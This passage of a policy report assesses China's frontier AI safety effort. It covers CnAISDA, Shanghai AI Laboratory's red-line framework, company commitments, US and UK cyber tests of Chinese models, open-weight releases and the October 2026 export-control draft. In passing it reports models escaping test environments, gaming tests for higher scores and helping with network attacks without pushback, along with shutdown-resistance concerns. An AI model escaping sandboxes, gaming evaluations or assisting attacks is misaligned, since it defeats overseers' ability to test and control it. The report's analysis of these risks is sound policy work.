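China has researchers who test AI models for severe risks, but none is known to have the power to demand a model from its developer before release. The network that represents China abroad had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025, and the leading developers have published little about how dangerous their models are. This evidence mostly favours the positioning reading on the fourth check, whether China commits people and money, with a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai as the main exception.

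### CnAISDA, a network of institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies whose staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. The institutes that followed in other countries formed an international network, which did not include China when it began, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that during 2024 several Chinese groups seemed to be bidding to become China's institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one.

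Beijing avoided picking a winner. CnAISDA, which its founders launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a coalition of bodies that already existed, and the Chinese name literally means "network". It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
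- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which both belong to MIIT

Unlike the other members, CCID has done little work on AI and mostly serves industry, including chipmakers and military suppliers. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development interests and balance the members who care about safety.

Those members include influential people. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council and has signed international statements about severe AI risks. Andrew Yao said at China's main AI conference, in Shanghai in 2024, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Because he said this in China, the warning was probably not meant only for foreigners.

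AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in October 2025, found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and that it used Tsinghua's address and phone number. The missing website suggests that CnAISDA does not aim to guide Chinese developers, since it would presumably want them to be able to read about it if it did. An NDRC official has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but the exact relationship is unclear.

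CnAISDA has no known power over developers. Britain's and America's institutes also began without legal power to block releases, so the main difference is that they have their own staff to test models and CnAISDA doesn't. Some of CnAISDA's members run tests, but they were already doing so before it was founded.

### What CnAISDA has produced

CnAISDA's known output is mostly meetings and documents. At its launch, it called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at WAIC, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

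A year later, the day after Xi's speech in Shanghai, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 70 attendees, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three dangers: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion. He also presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for rating how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are.

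This is useful work, but the members did it under their own names. The institute's account mentions no model that CnAISDA itself had tested and no threshold it had set, seventeen months after it called for them. Under the positioning reading, we would expect small bodies that mostly meet foreigners, and CnAISDA fits that description closely. Singer and colleagues likewise think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to have a part in global discussions. They also point out that CnAISDA gives its members more influence at home, which could matter more than anything it does in its own name.

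### The institutes that run tests

Among Chinese developers and research institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory provides the best evidence that China treats AI safety as a priority. It trains its own large models, so its engineers know first-hand how such systems work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes it as perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, and a research programme on trustworthy AI.

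In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. They covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each area, they proposed a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. A model below the yellow line needs only routine monitoring. One between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one past the red line should not be developed or deployed further. None of the models they tested had crossed a red line.

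The laboratory's tests are much closer to what safety researchers want than China's required tests, which cover 31 content risks. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were converging.

But the laboratory can't make anyone else use the framework. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory has a legal right to see models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its results affect regulators' approval. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would judge, so they would have good reason to object if it could delay their products.

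Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. His deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation, according to AI Safety in China. At the first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", and TC260 then listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. Zhou may have more influence through this role than through the laboratory. Chinese regulators use TC260's standards to decide which chatbots can launch, so the group is the most plausible route by which tests for severe risks could become compulsory.

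Beijing has other evaluators, including a city institute run by Zeng Yi, another of the people behind CnAISDA. The institute studies catastrophic risks and has built its own benchmark. But regulators don't seem to share his priorities. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators still focus mainly on information security and content.

### What the companies promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit. Each company would say which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing one. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of the signatories.

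In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made similar promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, according to Concordia AI (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among them. The alliance is close to the state. AI Frontiers describes it as part of CAICT, and a former vice minister of MIIT chairs its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part in this round, and there is no public explanation for its absence.

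AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with a frontier safety framework by then, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Z.ai still had no such framework in June 2026, about sixteen months after the Seoul deadline.

The Chinese signatories faced few consequences for missing the deadline, since nobody could punish them. The failure reflects worse on the developers than on the Chinese government, which didn't make the promise. But officials could have told the alliance's members to publish their frameworks, and there is no sign that they did.

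Western companies have a mixed record too. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. A published framework therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, but it lets outsiders see what a company has promised and notice when the company backs away from it.

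### What came with the latest models

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai don't appear to have published full tests for severe risks with their latest flagships.

**Moonshot.** The model card for *Kimi K3*, the document that describes the model to users, compares its benchmark scores with those of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other rivals. NVIDIA, which hosts a version of the model, lists the properties of its testing as "undisclosed". Buyers therefore cannot learn what Moonshot did to check whether the model is dangerous.

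When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it advertised the model's skill at finding software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai presented this skill as help for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai had therefore measured a dangerous ability and used it as a selling point, knowing that its safeguards might not last.

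**DeepSeek** has done some work on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered its methods for agents in October 2026. This work is relevant to loss of control because TC260's third framework describes models that broke out of tests to get higher scores. But outsiders can't learn from these methods how much bad behaviour remains.

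The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about how prone its models are to misaligned behaviour. The company has safety staff in both the Qwen model team and its wider security team.

Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, find the existing rules burdensome and give loss of control almost no attention. This would explain the gaps, since the rules don't require tests for severe risks. It also suggests that the laboratories would run such tests if the CAC required them before launch. ByteDance recently set up a safety department, according to Concordia AI, although most of a Chinese safety team's work could still be about content.

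### The AI Safety Index

In its index, the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Moonshot is not included. Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Zeng Yi, so it was not purely Western. The overall score uses the American grade-point scale, in which 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
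|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

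Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms but failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. This is roughly what one would expect, since their regulator checks content and labels but not weapons risks. The institute attributes the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership. Its reviewers called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity".

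Some Western companies also received low grades. Mistral, a French company, came last, and no company scored above D+ on existential safety. A Chinese company's low grade is therefore weaker evidence about Chinese intentions than it would be if every Western company had done well. The index also rewards openness, and Z.ai answered its survey while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

### Government tests of Chinese models

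The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models since 2025. It first compared three DeepSeek models with leading American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. It then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

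CAISI's results on safeguards are more relevant than a model's capabilities, which don't show how carefully its developer handled it. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 helped develop cyber exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, so Z.ai evidently put some work into its safeguards.

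CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 in 2026. In one test, they gave each model known vulnerabilities and measured how far it could turn them into working attacks. In another, each model had to attack a simulated company network through a long series of steps ending in data theft. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reported the exploit results, and TechInformed reported the network results.

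| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, average score | 32.2% | 76.2% | Not given |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | Not given |
| Network attack, average step reached | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* likewise reported that it helped "without pushback". Kimi K3 is therefore less dangerous than the best American models mainly because it is worse at hacking, and that protection will disappear as Moonshot's models improve.

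Concordia AI reported in late October that Moonshot had begun to curb the use of Kimi for cyber offence. If Moonshot did this in response to outside tests, such tests can influence a Chinese developer even without legal force. But new limits on Moonshot's service don't apply to copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Refusing more requests isn't always safer. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents because guardrails prevented American models from helping.

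According to The Straits Times, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, and American models have done the same.

### Concordia AI's own monitoring

Concordia AI, based in Beijing, runs a platform that tracks the risks of Chinese and foreign models over time. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It combines each model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards into a risk index, so a model can score high because it is highly capable, poorly safeguarded, or both.

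In the first round, in 2025, the highest index for loss of control had risen 50% in a year, more than in any other area. The indexes for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models peaked early in some areas and then improved.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of its platform, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in method could explain some of the increase.

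The May finding fits the incentives developers face in China. Developers that already train their chatbots to refuse political questions can use similar training to make them refuse questions about weapons. Training an agent to accept being switched off is a different problem, and no Chinese regulator yet requires developers to solve it.

### How these measurements can mislead

CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the department that restricts chip exports to China, and in its 2025 announcement it treated the spread of Chinese models as a concern alongside their security flaws. Its two main findings on Kimi K3, that it trails American models and that it is unsafe, are also both welcome in Washington. Britain's participation in the tests adds some credibility, but Britain is a close American ally. The conclusion about weak safeguards is more convincing because a panel that included Zeng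 Yi also rated Chinese developers poorly on risk assessment.

Chinese institutes may know more than they publish. CAICT tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and identified high risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results. CAICT's safety benchmark once included topics such as "appeal for power", but its update for early 2025 covered only hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT may have stopped running the other tests or only stopped publishing the results. If regulators see the full results and act on them in private, China's effort is larger than it looks, but outsiders have no reason to assume that this happens.

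Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power do less thorough testing. The argument suits companies that want more chips, but it may still be true, and a start-up can't match Google DeepMind's safety budget. Still, some tests need little computing power. Moonshot had the resources to compare Kimi K3 with at least five rival models, so it could presumably also have asked the model a few hundred questions about nerve agents. A chip shortage is a better excuse for skipping larger tests, such as running an agent for days to see whether it obeys an order to stop.

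## Open-weight releases and the talks about restricting them

As far as outsiders can tell, Beijing has never stopped a Chinese company from publishing a powerful model on safety grounds. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on the weights of the country's best models, but it offered automatic licences to companies that want to publish them. The fifth check is whether Beijing gives up growth or influence for the sake of safety, and its record at home so far fits the positioning reading better than the priority reading.

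### Why nobody can recall an open model

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, change the model or switch it off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

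Moonshot could not fix or withdraw every copy of Kimi K3, because people who have downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines without any connection to the company. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw, it could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it, and people with bad intentions would have the least reason to. Deleting the original files would achieve little because other copies would remain online.

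Users can bypass or remove the safeguards on an open-weight model. Filters that check requests and answers are part of the developer's service, so someone who runs the model privately can leave them out. The model's trained refusals depend on its parameters, which the user can change.

China's TC260 warns in Framework 3.0 that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update or repair every copy.

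Open-weight release affects the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of misuse. Each copy of an open model has an operator who can normally switch it off. But if the model turned out to resist shutdown during long tasks, no company or government could correct all the copies. Xi's calls for human control and for open source are hardest to reconcile in such a case.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the latest releases

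In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers. Its quality surprised people abroad, and observers soon predicted that Beijing would make Chinese labs stop releasing open-weight models. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the labs continued to release them.

The prediction looked more plausible in spring 2026, when Alibaba kept its top model closed for the first time. Some analysts wondered whether the government had asked it to. Then DeepSeek released the weights of V4 in April, and Moonshot and Z.ai published models too. Graham Webster concluded in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (2026) that Alibaba had probably made a business decision. ByteDance also keeps its best products closed, so the companies that publish their strongest work are mainly start-ups.

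By July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open model in the world by some measures. Kimi K3 followed later that month, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, released more open models.

### How far the open models lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Both figures are close to CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

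The gap in computing power looks larger. The biggest Chinese training runs used roughly 2×10^25 calculations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Colville puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10^26, five times as many. Chinese developers evidently build capable models with limited hardware, so a model's training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

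The lag matters because it gives defenders advance warning. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed American model, whose developer can monitor customers and restrict access. In July 2026 only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws. If a Chinese laboratory matched Mythos seven months after its debut and published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could use the Chinese model, but defenders would have had seven months to fix the flaws it can find.

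But a steady lag doesn't keep open models below a given level of danger. A model seven months behind the frontier can still be more capable than anything that existed a year ago. If American models keep improving and the lag stays the same, open models will gain each dangerous ability a few months after American models do. In The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point about Beijing's choices, saying that "some models will eventually become dangerous".

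China's lag behind American models also gives a worried government a legitimate reason to wait, because Chinese officials can see what those models do and act before their own companies catch up. That reason gets weaker each time a Chinese model matches an American one that the US government thought too dangerous to sell without restrictions.

### Why companies publish and Beijing approves

A company that publishes its model's weights loses revenue, since customers can run the model without paying it, but gains users. A European bank may hesitate to send its data to a server in Hangzhou, but it can download the model, adapt it and run it on its own computers. ChinaTalk argues that openness has won Chinese companies trust, a global following and brand recognition, which start-ups would struggle to buy.

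A shortage of computing power is another reason Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Many users then run the models on their own hardware, so the company doesn't have to serve everyone itself. Publishing also lets outside programmers adapt the models and find bugs, and lets rival laboratories study each other's designs instead of using scarce computing power to rediscover them.

These reasons may not last. Kendra Schaefer notes in the DigiChina forum that larger models cost more to train, which makes companies more tempted to charge for access. If more companies follow Alibaba, the number of open releases could fall for purely commercial reasons, and observers could easily mistake this for a safety policy.

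Beijing gains influence from open models. Schaefer calls their popularity a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives. In *Regulating Open Source*, Trivium China expects Beijing to press this advantage for as long as it can. The State Council already supports open source at home through AI Plus.

China is particularly targeting poorer countries, where many companies can't afford the best American models. Schaefer thinks Xi is betting that these countries will find a Shanghai-based organisation attractive. Some users in India already depend on Chinese open-weight models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the controls could leave Indian businesses unsure about future releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

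Restricting open models would therefore cost Beijing something it values. That makes this area a good place to look for a costly signal.

### The safety case for openness

Openness also has safety benefits. Researchers with the weights can study a model closely, repeat each other's tests and keep testing the same version after its developer has moved on to a newer one. With a closed model, they depend on whatever access the company gives them. TC260 lists faults in open models, but it also lists faults in closed ones, including opaque safety rules that outsiders struggle to audit and users can't adjust.

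Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 after the July attack. An investigator has to show a model malicious code and ask what it does, which can look much like an attacker's request. A company that runs the model on its own servers also keeps sensitive logs away from an outside supplier, which matters when the suspected attacker is another company's AI.

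The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for giving capable models to defenders, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. American companies could let verified security teams use less restricted versions of their models, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos to selected organisations. But Hugging Face needed help quickly, and vetting takes time. Small and foreign companies may never get onto an American company's list of approved users.

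The benefits of openly releasing a model at GLM-5.2's level may well outweigh the harm. The balance gets worse as models improve, because one attacker with a very capable model can exploit a flaw that thousands of defenders have to patch separately. A government could therefore sincerely support today's open releases and still intend to stop a later one. The fifth check is whether Beijing has prepared to do that.

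### The commerce ministry's meetings

In early July 2026 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month meeting leading AI companies to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. The sources said Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended, along with officials from the National Development and Reform Commission.

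Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models. One source said officials had also talked about making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and about restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Any limits might apply only to future models. Neither the two agencies nor the companies responded to Reuters, which could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect.

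The reported worries were mostly about the United States. Two sources said Chinese authorities feared that Mythos would find flaws in Chinese software and that Washington would use it against China. Nothing in the report suggests that officials feared misuse of Chinese open models. A government that wants to keep valuable technology worries about theft, leaks and foreign investors.

In May, Chinese legal experts at a roundtable had discussed a nonbinding proposal that was closer to a safety rule. A summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court described three levels of control. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or kept for domestic use.

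Xi praised open source in Shanghai on 17 July, about ten days after the Reuters report. Some foreign observers thought this settled the matter, but Webster disagreed because the next of Xi's four points was about security and control. The 2023 generative AI rule likewise gives equal weight to development and security. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

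Four days after the speech, the Financial Times reported that the ministry had discussed stopping foreigners from downloading model weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models and services, according to etnet's summary. According to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), the Financial Times also said that the measures might appear in the next revision of China's list of controlled technologies, but Reuters could not verify the report.

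### The October draft

That revision came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The commerce ministry said it had listened to major companies beforehand. This is consistent with the reports of summer meetings but doesn't confirm what anyone said there.

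A model's weights and other core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was known to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. The third could cover many more models because the draft doesn't say which of the many rankings count.

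The controls would depend on how a model leaves China. The table is based on the explanation the commerce ministry gave when it published the draft.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an API | No export control |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No export control |
| Through a new open-source release | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the company applies |
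| On a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Licence required |

The ministry softened the idea reported by the Financial Times. New releases of the strongest open models would need a license from the ministry, but it promised to approve them almost immediately. It also promised easier exports for joint projects among WAICO members, using access to Chinese technology to make membership more attractive.

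Most of this is still a proposal, but an interim registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, licensing model weights abroad is among the cases that need registration. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision with such an interim system.

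On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The process took at most six days. IT之家's report doesn't mention any test for dangerous abilities. The same account said that AI companies could continue selling abroad "as usual", according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. State media evidently wanted to reassure foreign customers, who had reason to worry about losing their supply of models.

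The consultation closed on 15 November. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

Analysts disagree about how much the licences will matter. Colville asks whether they will be extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is still allowing open releases while showing that it can stop them. That seems right, because an official who has to issue a licence can also delay it, even one the ministry calls automatic, and companies will know this when they decide what to publish.

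### Does the absence of limits show a lack of concern?

In July, Webster argued that Beijing had the power to limit open releases, so the absence of limits suggested that any concern officials had about the security risks had not outweighed their other aims.

Beijing clearly has the power to restrict open-weight releases. The CAC delayed chatbot releases in 2023, and the commerce ministry created a registration requirement for technology exports overnight in October. Webster wrote in July that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models, so there would have been few substitutes if Beijing had stopped those releases. Beijing therefore can't easily argue that restraint would be pointless because others would publish similar models.

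It is less certain that this inaction shows a lack of concern. Officials may have judged that current models weren't dangerous enough to justify restrictions, a reasonable judgment given that Chinese models lag behind American ones. Or they may have been worried but slow to act, because several agencies with different aims had to agree. Reuters had just reported that the ministry was discussing limits, so in July a rule may still have been on its way.

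Private pressure is harder to rule out. If officials quietly told a company to hold back a model, outsiders could not distinguish that from a commercial decision. Alibaba's closed model is the obvious candidate for such pressure, but the open releases that followed make a general order to withhold models unlikely.

Webster's inference became stronger in October. Before then, officials could allow a release by doing nothing. The ministry now has a procedure for asking questions before a release, and it chose to promise near-immediate approval for open-source models. A government that feared these models might have asked companies to show that their safeguards worked or to wait for an outside test. Officials had a specific reason to do so, because British and American testers had already shown that Kimi K3 would attempt cyberattacks when asked.

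The inference still applies only to models at today's level. It doesn't show how Beijing would handle an open model that could match Mythos or guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

### A safety rule or a rule for keeping technology at home?

The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and it repeated Xi's line about keeping AI under human control. These stated reasons don't reveal the ministry's motive, because it would probably mention safety even if it only wanted to protect Chinese technology. The details of a rule are better evidence of motive because they are harder to fake.

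| Detail | A rule aimed at severe risks | A rule aimed at keeping technology | The October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | Dangerous abilities found in tests | Size, rank or commercial value | Mostly size, compute and rank, with separate items for cyber abilities |
| Who can't download the weights | Everyone, including people in China | Foreigners | Covers only transfers abroad |
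| What companies must report | Results of safety tests | Buyers, ownership and intended use | Recipient, type of technology, end use and secrecy grade |
| When control ends | When defences are good enough | When the technology is no longer advanced | When the technology is no longer advanced |

The second row may be the most useful. A Chinese criminal with a dangerous model is as much of a threat as a foreign one, and a model that resists shutdown does so in any country, so a government worried about either would restrict public downloads inside China too. If it only wanted to keep foreign competitors from copying the model, it could leave Chinese users alone. Blocking only foreign downloads would also be a weak safeguard, since one person in China could pass on a copy.

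The draft's ranking condition is especially hard to explain as a safety measure. A model could need a licence because it was among the ten safest in the world or among the ten cheapest to train. Competitors would want such a model, but neither trait makes it dangerous. The ministry also said it would remove technologies from the list once they were outdated. This fits a list of national assets more naturally, though it might make sense for safety if better models were already freely available everywhere.

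The list's history supports the same conclusion. China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In recent years Beijing has used the list mainly for technologies in which it dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. The October draft also covers solar panels.

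Some provisions fit the state-control reading better. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the data whose leak Beijing considers most dangerous to the state. It would also ban certain tools for spotting deepfakes in data that crosses China's borders, and restrict translation systems for languages spoken in China.

The best evidence for a safety motive is the proposed ban on certain AI tools for cyberattacks. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes these tools as systems that generate malicious code and change it to avoid detection, and that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The criteria also include escaping sandboxes and self-replication, which worry both TC260 and Western safety researchers. Automatic licences apply to restricted technologies, so a company presumably could not use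 one to publish a banned system.

It is unclear whether this ban could cover general-purpose models like Kimi K3 or only specialised hacking tools. If the ministries applied it to general-purpose models, it would be China's first known limit on open releases based on a dangerous ability. Otherwise, a laboratory could publish a model that writes such code as one of many skills. Technology for finding software flaws, which Z.ai advertised with GLM-5.3, is only on the restricted list.

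ChinaTalk points out that the controls would also give companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the final rules arrive, because weights that are already public would be exempt. Export officials can defend the exemption, since nobody can recall published weights. But for the same reason, a regulator worried about severe risks would not want companies to hurry their releases.

Beijing may soon face a harder choice about open releases because Chinese models are getting larger. DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion. It would be strong evidence for the priority reading if the ministry barred one of these companies from releasing a model for download, in China as well as abroad, but let foreigners keep using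 it through a monitored service. Blocking only foreign downloads would mainly show that the model had become too valuable to give away.

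## What China proposes and refuses in international talks on AI

There is no public sign that China has ever offered in international talks to limit its own frontier developers in a way other countries could check. Its proposals are mostly about access to AI for poorer countries. When the heads of American AI laboratories called for slower development in September 2026, Beijing refused and did not propose a different limit. On the fifth check, whether Beijing gives up growth or influence for safety, its diplomacy best fits the positioning reading. But Washington has not offered such a limit either, and the two governments have agreed to set up an alert channel that could one day require both to report their own failures.

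### What three Chinese proposals would require

China's main proposals are a UN resolution, an action plan and a new international organisation.

The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building here means helping countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it, as China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. China asked for training, technical cooperation and a business environment that doesn't discriminate between countries, presumably with American technology controls in mind. The resolution excludes military AI, has only general language about safe and trustworthy systems, and is not binding.

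Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about innovation, adoption by industry, infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries. The point on safety calls for timely risk assessments, a widely accepted safety framework, a system for testing models, and sharing of information about threats. Governments could build on these ideas, but the plan sets no capability level at which a developer must stop and gives no outside body the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

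Xi first spoke publicly about the organisation, WAICO, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea in late 2025, where he said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. WAICO had 29 founding signatories in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) counted 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, that formed AI partnerships with China at WAIC that month. These are presumably the founders other than China.

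WAICO could in principle do more than the resolution or the action plan, because it rests on an agreement that China's legislature has ratified. Rules on dangerous models would constrain China more than almost any other member, since few of the others have frontier developers, so Beijing would be making a real sacrifice for safety if the members agreed on them. But the members have little reason to press for such rules. Many of them want Chinese technology, and the commerce ministry promised them easier access to it in its October draft on export controls.

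| Proposal | Access and development | Severe risks | Can others verify or enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
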